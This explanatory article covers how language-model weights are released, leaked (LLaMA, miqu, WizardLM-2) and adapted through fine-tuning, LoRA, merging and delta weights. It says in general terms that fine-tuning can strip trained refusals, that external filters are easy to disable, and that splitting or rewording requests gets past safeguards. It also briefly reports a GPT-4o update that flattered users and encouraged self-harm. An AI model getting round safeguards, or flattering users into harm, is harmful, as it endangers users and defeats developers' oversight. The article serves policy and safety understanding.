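# Leaked and Partially Released Language Models and Their Effects on Downstream Safety

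## Model weights, safeguards and degrees of release

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights, ordinary software and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to them. Others release open-weight models, whose weights the public can download. Weights have also leaked without the developer's consent, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023.

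Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models now lag the best closed models by about four months on average. Safety questions about models outside their developers' control therefore concern nearly current technology.

### What weights are

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of small calculating units with connections between them. A weight is the strength of one connection, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. During training the network makes a prediction, a formula scores the error, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. In its simplest form the rule is:

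new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error, ∂L/∂w is how fast the error changes as the weight w changes, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After training on trillions of words, the weights encode grammar, facts and ways of responding. These are spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can delete a sentence from the file. Anyone who has the file can continue training the model by applying the same rule to different text.

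Producing model weights takes far more resources than copying them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, the larger of which has 116.8 billion weights. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The file is 60.8 GiB, which a one-gigabit connection can copy in roughly ten minutes, and the model runs on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory.

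Larger models need more hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight H100s even at reduced numerical precision, which meant spending at least $200,000 on chips alone. Users can avoid buying the chips by renting machines from a cloud provider. The largest open-weight models have since grown. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral had released Large 4, which has more than twice as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B.

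### From base model to assistant

Training has two main stages. The first, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. It produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its training data. A base model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

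Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. The model also learns to refuse requests at this stage. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to decline a wide range of requests, such as those for illicit advice, and to resist prompts written to get around the refusals.

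Fine-tuning means further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a publisher on its house style. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what pre-training does, and narrower methods cost even less, sometimes with some loss of performance. Developers use fine-tuning to add refusals, and other people can use it to remove them because it acts on the same weights.

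### In-model and system safeguards

Most people use a model through a larger product. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers can put safeguards in the model itself or in the system around it.

In-model safeguards are part of the weights, so anyone who copies the weights also gets the safeguards. They include trained refusal and the absence of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI tried to achieve the latter in gpt-oss by filtering harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity material, out of the pre-training data. Someone who downloads gpt-oss and runs it unaltered gets a model that refuses much of what OpenAI trained it to refuse.

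A system safeguard is outside the weights. Examples include:

- filters that check what users type and what the model returns
- monitoring of accounts for patterns of misuse
- limits on how many requests a user can make
- suspending or banning an account.

External safeguards such as filters are not part of the weights file. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable. OpenAI tells businesses that adopt gpt-oss that they may have to add their own safeguards to match the protections on its hosted models. It called the document a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems that use gpt-oss.

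Companies that host models rely on several layers of safeguards at once. Users can still get harmful answers out of well-trained models by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking parts, so Bengio and colleagues describe systems that put filters and monitors around a safety-trained model. Someone who copies the weights gets the model without those filters and monitors, and can alter its safety training. A copied base model has not been trained to refuse requests at all.

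### Degrees of release

Between secrecy and full publication there are several intermediate arrangements. The standard account of them is Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), which drew on systems announced from 2018 to 2022 and set out six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Solaiman treated gating, meaning the selection of users, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting or with downloads. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale but give fine-tuning through an API its own level. Putting the two together gives seven degrees:

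- Internal use. Only the developer's staff can run the model. DeepMind's Gopher was an example when Solaiman wrote.
- Hosted app. The public uses the model through a website or app, and the weights stay on the developer's servers.
- API. An application programming interface lets outside software send requests to the model. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way.
- Fine-tuning API. Customers supply training examples and the developer runs the fine-tuning. Customers can use the result but never receive its weights.
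- Gated download. Approved applicants receive the weights. Hugging Face, the main site for publishing models, lets a model's author require access requests, which the author can accept or reject.
- Open weights. Anyone can download the weights, but the developer keeps back the training data and often the training code. DeepSeek's R1 is an example.
- Weights with data and code. Outsiders can also study how the developer made the model and try to reproduce it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists the OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 here.

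In a staged release, a developer moves a model through the degrees in this list over time, so staged release is not listed separately. The table shows which controls the developer keeps at each degree.

| Degree of release | Monitor use? | Ban a user? | Correct the model? | Withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hosted app | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
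| API | Yes | Yes | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Fine-tuning API | Yes, including the training data customers supply | Yes | Yes, but customers' versions may need separate fixes | Yes, including customers' versions |
| Gated download | No; the developer knows only who received a copy | Can refuse further downloads, but cannot stop use of a copy | Can offer a new version, but cannot replace copies | Can end downloads, but cannot recall copies |
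| Open weights | No | No | Can offer a new version, but cannot replace copies | Can take down its own page, but cannot recall copies |
| Weights with data and code | No | No | As above; others can also retrain the model | As above |

Outsiders can learn more about a model fairly steadily down the list, but the developer loses most of its control in a single step, between the fine-tuning API and the gated download, when the weights first leave its machines.

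A developer can shut off a model it hosts, but it cannot recall weights it has released. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss on August 5, 2025. The first version of GPT-5, whose weights it has not released, is dated August 7. OpenAI will shut GPT-5 off in its standard API on December 11, 2026, along with any versions that customers fine-tuned. It acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that after release it could neither add protections to that model nor revoke access.

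A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it in an emergency, just as it can retire an old product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face when they wrote. Nobody could have rolled that model back, because OpenAI could publish a repaired version but could not make anyone install it.

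A developer can also narrow what it offers. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, existing customers will lose the ability to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-service platform on January 6, 2027. This moves access to GPT models one degree back towards closure, an option developers don't have for models whose weights are already public.

Solaiman considers gating unreliable for downloads because the developer cannot see whether an approved user shares a login or sends the file to a colleague. Gating still hinders casual users and records the model's first recipients, but its effectiveness depends on every recipient keeping to the terms.

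"Yes" in the table means that the developer can act. The developer may not be monitoring use, and a user who splits a harmful task into many harmless requests is hard to spot. Each answer also applies to only one channel. DeepSeek published the weights of its v3 model and also sold access to it through an API. It could ban a customer from the API, but that customer could download the weights and keep using the model.

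### Leaks and partial releases

A leak is an unplanned move along this range, in which someone distributes the weights beyond the people the developer allowed to have them. Leaks can start from any degree of release at which the weights are restricted. Stability AI, for example, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

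A leaked copy and a published copy of the same file are technically identical, but the developer may have prepared for them very differently. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned its own copies for harmful biological and cyber tasks to see how far an attacker might get. Its safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned copies stayed below the company's threshold for high capability. A developer that expects to keep a model on its own servers has less reason to run that test and more reason to rely on filters and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could bring the risks of an open-weight release with none of the mitigations, and closed models are more capable on average.

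In a partial release, the developer chooses to withhold a component, a model size or a capability, or to withhold access for a period of time or from a group of users. By this definition, most models described as open are partial releases. Mozilla compared 16 notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, and none supplied the information about training data that the definition requires. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for the term "open-weight" because "open source" overstates how much the developer has disclosed. They also argue for it on grounds of risk, because the weights are the component that lets other people repurpose a model. Withholding the data therefore limits scrutiny and reproduction much more than it limits misuse.

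### Benefits of open weights

Privacy is the most immediate benefit. A clinic or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential records to another company. As Solaiman and colleagues point out, it can also keep the same version for as long as it likes. An API customer has to switch when the provider retires a model. The table lists the developer's ability to monitor use as a lost control, but these users do not want to be monitored.

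Open weights also allow research that an API does not. Outsiders can examine a model's internal calculations, repeat an experiment on an unchanged version and look for faults without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the state of the art. Wider access makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw, though Bengio and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

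Released weights also let others adapt a model. Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a university or small company can afford to fine-tune an existing one. Either may want a model for a minority language or a specialised task that no large provider has a commercial reason to serve. Mozilla gives the example of East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal.

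The political argument for giving access is that a few wealthy companies should not decide alone how such a powerful technology behaves and who may use it. Solaiman calls this one of the most prominent reasons, and adds that these companies are mostly Western while people use their systems everywhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) goes further, arguing that restricting access may itself undermine safety, though it accepts that fine-tuning can remove a model's guardrails with very little computing power.

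People need more than the weights to get these benefits in practice. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure. Publishing weights also has a limited effect on concentrated power. Outsiders control their own copies, but the organisations that can afford pre-training still decide what to build and whether to publish the next model.

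## How language models have leaked

In most publicly documented leaks of language models, the weights came from someone who was entitled to have them. The best-documented case is LLaMA, a family of models that Meta shared with selected researchers in February 2023 and that anyone could download a week later. Since then, an employee of a customer of the French company Mistral has leaked one of its models, and other models have appeared online before their developers were ready to release them.

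### LLaMA, 2023

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (February 24, 2023) described models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. These were base models, so nobody had trained them to refuse harmful requests. Meta wanted to help researchers without large computing budgets study problems such as bias and misinformation. It published the code for running LLaMA but restricted the weights. Academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial use.

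On Friday, March 3, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. A torrent lets people download files from one another's computers instead of from a central server. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

The torrent included a working download link to Meta's servers, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and found the link among the files that had already arrived. Presser publicised the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later, Presser had put a full copy of the weights on a Cloudflare storage service, where others could download it.

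The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the official version and found that they matched, according to *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* in The Verge. Presser's torrent software also recognised the files from Meta's server as identical to those in the torrent.

Some people suspected that a Meta employee had leaked the model. Presser thought an approved applicant was more likely, because Meta appeared to issue a separate link to each one. The link supports this explanation, though someone else could have obtained it from the applicant. Presser expected that Meta could identify the recipient by checking the link against its records. Meta would not answer The Verge's questions about the leak's source.

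Meta then tried to limit copies online. It asked Hugging Face to remove material related to LLaMA, and a staff member posted a public notice of one request, titled *Legal issue(s)*. The notice invited Meta and the page's owner to respond in public. Vice reported in *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had warned users not to upload the weights.

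On March 20, 17 days after the torrent appeared, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, which held the download script. Meta's representative had looked at a sample of the repository's forks, which are copies made by other users, and believed that most or all of them also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. This made the script harder to find, but it did not stop the torrent or delete anyone's copy of the model, because the script only fetched the weights from another site.

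Meta defended its decision to share LLaMA even as it sent these requests. A spokesperson acknowledged to Vice that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but said the release strategy let Meta "balance responsibility and openness". The company also said it would continue its open research, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* (2023). In July 2023 it released Llama 2 much more widely, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

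Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that the leak had left LLaMA in the worst position of all, because most of the public still had little access to it while any malicious user who looked for it could get it. Stella Biderman, who directs the research laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that companies would find it harder to release models if recipients did not respect the terms.

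On June 6, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak (U.S. Senate, 2023). They said Meta should have expected the model to spread. They accepted that open models could help research and competition, but wrote that Meta appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment.

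The senators asked nine questions and requested answers by June 15. They wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to prevent redistribution. They also asked whether Meta had considered offering access through an API instead.

In one of the senators' examples, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA complied. The example partly compared an assistant with a base model, but it supported the senators' complaint that Meta had released the weights with little protection against misuse. Their evidence of actual misuse was weaker. They mentioned people using LLaMA to write dating profiles and messages, and incorrect and troubling answers from Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and soon took offline.

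Zuckerberg declined to comment on the senators' letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source AI*. The experts in that article feared political pressure over the leak would discourage open-source AI more generally.

### Why copies spread

The size of a weights file depends mainly on how many weights it holds and how many bits the file uses for each one:

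size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 130 GB (65 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes). At 4 bits, they take up about 33 GB.

| Number of weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 65 billion (largest LLaMA) | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |
| 70 billion (Mistral's leaked model) | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |
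| 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B) | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB |

The formula closely matches the real LLaMA files. The four models' announced sizes add up to 118 billion weights, which would take up 236 GB at 16 bits each. The page for Presser's download script, *llama-dl*, lists their total size as 235 GB, which would fit on a 256 GB memory stick.

Quantisation reduces the number of bits used to store each weight. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values and four bits only 16, so quantisation rounds the weights and usually loses some accuracy. A common method divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block a scale, *s*. It then replaces each weight *w* with a small whole number *q*, chosen so that *w* ≈ *s* × *q*. The file also has to store the scales, so a 4-bit file is usually a little larger than the size given in the table. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, averages about 4.5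 bits per weight.

Quantisation also lets a model run on cheaper hardware. Biderman told The Verge that computing requirements would be the main limit on using LLaMA, and that most people did not own the hardware for the largest version. Its weights are too big for a graphics processor with 80 GB of memory at 16 bits, but at 8 bits they are 65 GB, which leaves some room for the calculations. Within days of the leak, a user quoted on Presser's page reported running the model at 8 bits on one rented processor for $1.50 an hour.

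Using the model still took some skill. Many early users thought LLaMA's output was poor. Presser traced much of the problem to the default settings in Meta's sample code, which did nothing to prevent repetition. He changed the settings, got much better text and shared the changes, so people who downloaded the model later could benefit without understanding the problem themselves.

Presser downloaded all four models in 98 minutes at about 40 megabytes per second. The torrent was slower on March 4, at about 11 megabytes per second, so the full set would take roughly six hours. If everyone with a copy passed one on every six hours, the number of copies would double each time, and one copy would become 1,024 after 60 hours. Real downloads are less regular, but the example shows how little time a developer has to react. Removing 99% of 1,000 copies would still leave ten, and any of them could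 be shared again.

Distribution is also cheap. A thousand downloads of the full LLaMA set total 235 terabytes. Cloud companies normally charge for data leaving their servers, and Presser estimated that distributing a popular model could cost thousands of dollars, but the Cloudflare service he chose had no such charge. A torrent avoids most of the cost because the people downloading the files also supply them to others.

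### A leak through a customer: miqu

In January 2024 a language model called miqu appeared online, and a link to it circulated on 4chan. Users noticed that it performed unusually well and wondered whether it came from Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it did and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4 performance*.

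Mensch described miqu as an old model. Mistral had built it by further training Meta's Llama 2 so that the company could start working quickly with a few customers. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that miqu still equalled or beat Mixtral, then the strongest model whose weights Mistral had published, in most early tests by users. These tests were informal, but they show why people wanted a model that its developer considered out of date.

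The leaked copy was quantised and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer recognise a model or trace a copy. A watermark does not stop anyone from running or sharing the weights, but it may discourage a recipient who knows about it and fears being identified. Mensch attributed the leak to a customer's employee but did not say in the statement whether the watermark had helped.

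Participants in *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, had different views of the leak. One asked whether quantisation had removed the watermark. Another asked Mensch to release the whole model now that a copy was public. A third called the model stolen and argued that such behaviour drives people away from open-source work.

Miqu resembles LLaMA in that the developer had deliberately given the file to people outside the company. Meta relied on approved researchers to follow its licence, while Mistral relied on a commercial customer to control its own staff. Giving the weights to more people increases the chance that one of them will leak. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is:

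1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 10% for 100 recipients and 63% for 1,000. These probabilities are illustrative, and real recipients differ in how careful they are. A recipient may also store the file where many employees can reach it, so counting approved organisations can understate the number of people who could leak it.

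### Files published too early

Meta planned to publicly release Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024, but a copy allegedly appeared on Hugging Face and 4chan the day before. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* put the copy's size at almost 820 GB, close to the 810 GB that 405 billion weights should take at 16 bits. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* gave 763.84 GB, which is about 820 GB if that figure is in binary units.

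The matching sizes make the reports more plausible but do not prove that the files were genuine. Meta is not known to have publicly confirmed them, and the evidence is much weaker than for LLaMA. NewBeeNLP suggested that the owner of a Hugging Face repository had not made it private in time. If so, vetting recipients more carefully would not have prevented the leak.

Anyone who obtained Meta's weights early gained about a day, because Meta went ahead with its release. An early leak would matter more if the developer were still testing the model, or if the tests led it to cancel the launch. Users also reported seeing files for OpenAI's gpt-oss online shortly before its release in August 2025. A list of files shows that something was uploaded, but running the model requires the complete weights, which OpenAI was about to publish anyway.

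Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2 in mid-April 2024 and removed it within hours. They had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, according to their statement of April 16, which Android Authority reproduced. Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve models before publication, as an employee explained in a report summarised in Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The board tested whether a model could carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent content.

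By the time Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, several people had downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet. OctoAI, which had offered the model to its customers, published its own results in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*. Testing at this stage could inform users about the model but could no longer affect whether the weights became public.

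The missed test does not show that WizardLM-2 was more harmful than other models. Microsoft's own researchers released the model, so its publication was not a leak in the usual sense.

### Who held the file and what failed

The table sorts the cases by who held the weights just before they spread. The entries for LLaMA and Llama 3.1 405B are the most likely explanations but are unconfirmed.

| Case | Who held the file | Which control failed | What the developer did |
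|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, March 2023 | Probably a researcher approved by Meta | Vetting of applicants and the licence | Closed the download link and requested takedowns |
| miqu, January 2024 | An employee of a Mistral customer | The customer's control over its staff | Confirmed the leak |
| WizardLM-2, April 2024 | Microsoft's own researchers | Safety approval before publication | Deleted the official copies |
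| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Someone preparing the files for launch, if the reports are right | Privacy setting on the repository | Released the model as planned |

Each failure calls for a different precaution. Meta could have offered LLaMA through an API, though that would have limited research. Mistral could have hosted its model for early customers, but it would then have had to handle their data and requests itself. For WizardLM-2, the publishing system could have blocked the upload until the safety board approved it. A developer preparing a public launch can keep the files on its own systems until just before release, so that a wrong setting has less time to expose them.

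These precautions do little against an intruder who copies the weights directly from the developer, or an employee who takes them.

### Leading closed models

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a leak or theft of the weights of a leading closed model, such as the main GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The closest confirmed case is Miqu, whose weights Mistral had not published, but Mensch described it as an old model and it was not among the most capable systems of its time.

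The lack of a confirmed theft is limited evidence that none has happened. The LLaMA and miqu leaks became known because someone posted the weights publicly. A government or criminal group that stole a model might prefer to use it quietly. Copying the weights also leaves the original in place, so a developer without good access logs might not notice. If it did notice, it might not announce the theft.

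In 2024, Eugene van der Watt's article *Meta releases Llama 3.1 models, sticks with open strategy* quoted an argument for open release that stealing models small enough for a thumb drive was "relatively easy" and that most technology companies were poorly prepared to prevent it. A model with a trillion weights would take up 2,000 GB at 16 bits per weight or 500 GB at 4 bits. Sending the larger file out of a network at the speed of Presser's LLaMA download would take about 14 hours. A developer that limits and monitors outgoing data would have a chance to stop the transfer, but a thief could instead copy the whole file to a portable drive.

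Reported AI leaks often involve test scores, source code or internal documents rather than model weights. Neowin's *Leaked benchmarks suggest Meta Llama 3.1 405B model may outperform OpenAI's GPT-4o* (2024) reported that Reddit users had shared what appeared to be Llama 3.1's test scores before Meta released the model. Nobody could use those scores to run it. Leaked source code may reveal how a company's product works, and internal documents may describe how the company trained a model, but neither contains the trained weights.

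Unauthorised account access can be confused with a weights leak because both let an outsider use the model. When people gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the weights stayed on servers they did not control.

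## How new models are built from released or leaked weights

Anyone who has a model's weights can change them and share the result, called a derivative model. Making one may cost a few hundred dollars or almost nothing, because another organisation has already paid for the original training.

Most derivatives on Hugging Face come from one of four methods.

| Method | Starting materials | What changes | Main cost | Result |
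|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | A model and training examples | Potentially every weight | Several times the memory needed to load the model | A full-size copy |
| LoRA | A model and training examples | A small set of added numbers, while the original weights stay fixed | About the memory needed to load the model | A small add-on file or a full-size copy |
| Quantisation | A finished model | The precision of the weights | Little or no training | A smaller copy |
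| Merging | Two or more models of the same shape | The weights, which the maker combines by arithmetic | No training | Usually a full-size copy |

### Full fine-tuning

In full fine-tuning, a developer continues training an existing model on new examples. This can change every weight, so the result is a new file as large as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) uses GPT-3 to show how much storage this can require. One copy of the model's 175 billion weights takes up 350 GB, so separate versions for 100 tasks would take up 35 TB.

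Training also needs much more memory than running the model. For each weight, Adam, a widely used training algorithm, stores running averages of recent gradients, which show how the error changes with that weight, and of their squares. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) puts the total at about three times the memory needed to load the weights. Hu and colleagues put the total for GPT-3 at 1.2 TB.

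### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces these costs by training a small correction to the weights. A language model holds most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. LoRA freezes a matrix W and adds the product of two narrower matrices to it:

W' = W + BA

W has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, so the product BA has the same shape as W. The rank, *r*, limits how complex the correction can be. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so every row of BA is a multiple of A. A higher rank allows more varied corrections but requires more numbers.

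Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. At rank 8, B and A each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 entries. Training therefore adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W contains. If a model had 32 layers of this width and the maker adapted two matrices in each, the whole correction would contain about 4.2 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they would take about 8.4 MB, which is small enough to email.

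At the start of training, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base. Training then changes A and B but leaves W unchanged. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant that controls the size of the correction.

LoRA relies on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task requires only a low-rank change to its weights. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 entries wide. LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 TB to 350 GB, and the file for each new task from 350 GB to 35 MB. On RoBERTa, an older language model with 355 million weights, LoRA trained 0.8 million numbers and averaged 89.0 on a set of language-understanding tests, against 88.9 for full fine-tuning. These were narrow tasks, so LoRA may not match full fine-tuning on everything.

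The maker can publish A and B alone, as an adapter that works only with the original model, or calculate W + BA once and publish the full set of new weights. *BaLoRA* (2026) still uses the same basic formula and notes that a model with the adapter merged in needs no more compute to run than the original.

### Quantisation and merging

Quantisation shrinks a model's file by rounding the weights, and it doesn't teach the model anything new. For example, if a block of weights has a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes the whole number 3, which the computer later reads as 3 × 0.1 = 0.30. People usually quantise a model after fine-tuning it, so the same derivative may appear in several sizes.

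Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

merged weight = λ × weight from model 1 + (1 − λ) × weight from model 2

Developers can merge two models by averaging their corresponding weights. An equal average of 0.2 and 0.6, for example, gives a merged weight of 0.4. The models' weight matrices must have the same shapes, and merging usually works best when both models come from the same base, because their corresponding weights are then more likely to have similar functions. A developer might merge a model tuned for medicine with one tuned for French to try to get both abilities. Merging needs no training examples, but the developer has to test the merged model to find out whether it kept those abilities.

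*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that merged models are much rarer than other derivatives. Their histories are also more complicated, because a fine-tuned model normally has one parent, while a merged model has at least two, each of which may have its own licence and faults.

### What people built from LLaMA

People began adapting LLaMA within days of the leak in March 2023. Georgi Gerganov, a software developer, wrote llama.cpp, a program that runs quantised models on ordinary computers. The programmer Simon Willison reported in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that by March 14 LLaMA was running on an older Pixel 5 phone at one second per token (a word or part of a word), or about a minute and 40 seconds for a 100-token answer. People had also run the smallest LLaMA on a Raspberry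 Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Willison described both devices as extremely slow.

LLaMA was a base model, so it was poor at following instructions. Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), published ten days after the torrent appeared, showed how cheaply that could be changed. The researchers used 175 human-written instructions and answers as examples for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which generated 52,000 new pairs for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA on the new pairs. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation.

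The researchers then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on those pairs, which took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small and the judges had built Alpaca, but it showed that a cheap derivative could resemble a commercial assistant on everyday requests.

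*Vicuna* (2023) followed on March 30. LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, made it by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost about $300 on spare cloud capacity that the provider could reclaim at any time. The group estimated that the run would otherwise have cost about $1,000.

LMSYS had GPT-4 score Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not good at judging coding and mathematics. The figures for computing time and money are firmer evidence than the scores. Meta used 82,000 processor-hours to train the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, while Alpaca's fine-tuning took 24 processor-hours. The Stanford and LMSYS cost figures leave out what Meta spent on LLaMA and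 what OpenAI spent on the models whose answers Stanford and LMSYS used.

Alpaca inherited LLaMA's ban on commercial use. Taori and colleagues also noted that OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models. They published their data and training code but held back the weights while they asked Meta for guidance. They put a content filter and a watermark on their public demonstration, and acknowledged that people could avoid both by training their own version. They later closed the demonstration, citing hosting costs and an inadequate filter.

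Academic researchers could get LLaMA from Meta, so projects like these did not need the leak. But the leak gave many more people the base model they needed to use the results.

### Delta weights

LMSYS wanted to share Vicuna without distributing LLaMA. It therefore published delta weights, the differences between the weights of the two models:

delta = Vicuna weight − LLaMA weight

If a LLaMA weight was 0.31 and the corresponding Vicuna weight was 0.34, the delta was 0.03. Someone with LLaMA's weights could recover Vicuna by adding each delta to the corresponding weight. Without LLaMA's weights, the file of deltas could not run as a language model. LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* warned that the delta "cannot be used directly".

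A LoRA adapter also describes a change to a base model, but it stores the change as two small matrices. Vicuna's delta had an entry for each weight, so the file was about as large as the model.

LMSYS said it released Vicuna as deltas to comply with LLaMA's licence. Only people approved by Meta were supposed to have the LLaMA weights needed to rebuild Vicuna, but anyone could download the leaked weights and add the deltas to them. Other projects also released deltas. The European Open Source AI Index, which records how open different models are, lists StableVicuna as a delta release and notes that leaked LLaMA weights circulated widely.

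Users soon no longer had to add the deltas to LLaMA's weights themselves. The commit history of one Hugging Face repository shows that a third party posted Vicuna's combined weights on April 3, 2023, four days after LMSYS announced the model. Others did the same with Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley. The page for one repackaged copy describes how its maker added Koala's deltas to LLaMA and then produced 4-bit, 5-bit and 8-bit versions for llama.cpp. Releasing only the deltas let the original researchers avoid redistributing Meta's weights, but it did not control who could use the finished models.

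### Model families in 2026

Developers now release many capable base models openly, so most people who want to build a derivative do not need leaked weights or deltas. In 2025 Laufer and colleagues analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced licences across 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative, which suggests that hundreds of thousands of derivatives already existed. The count includes image and speech models as well as language models, and it misses derivatives whose makers did not name a base model. By November 2026 Hugging Face had about 3.27 million public model repositories, so the number of derivatives has probably grown considerably.

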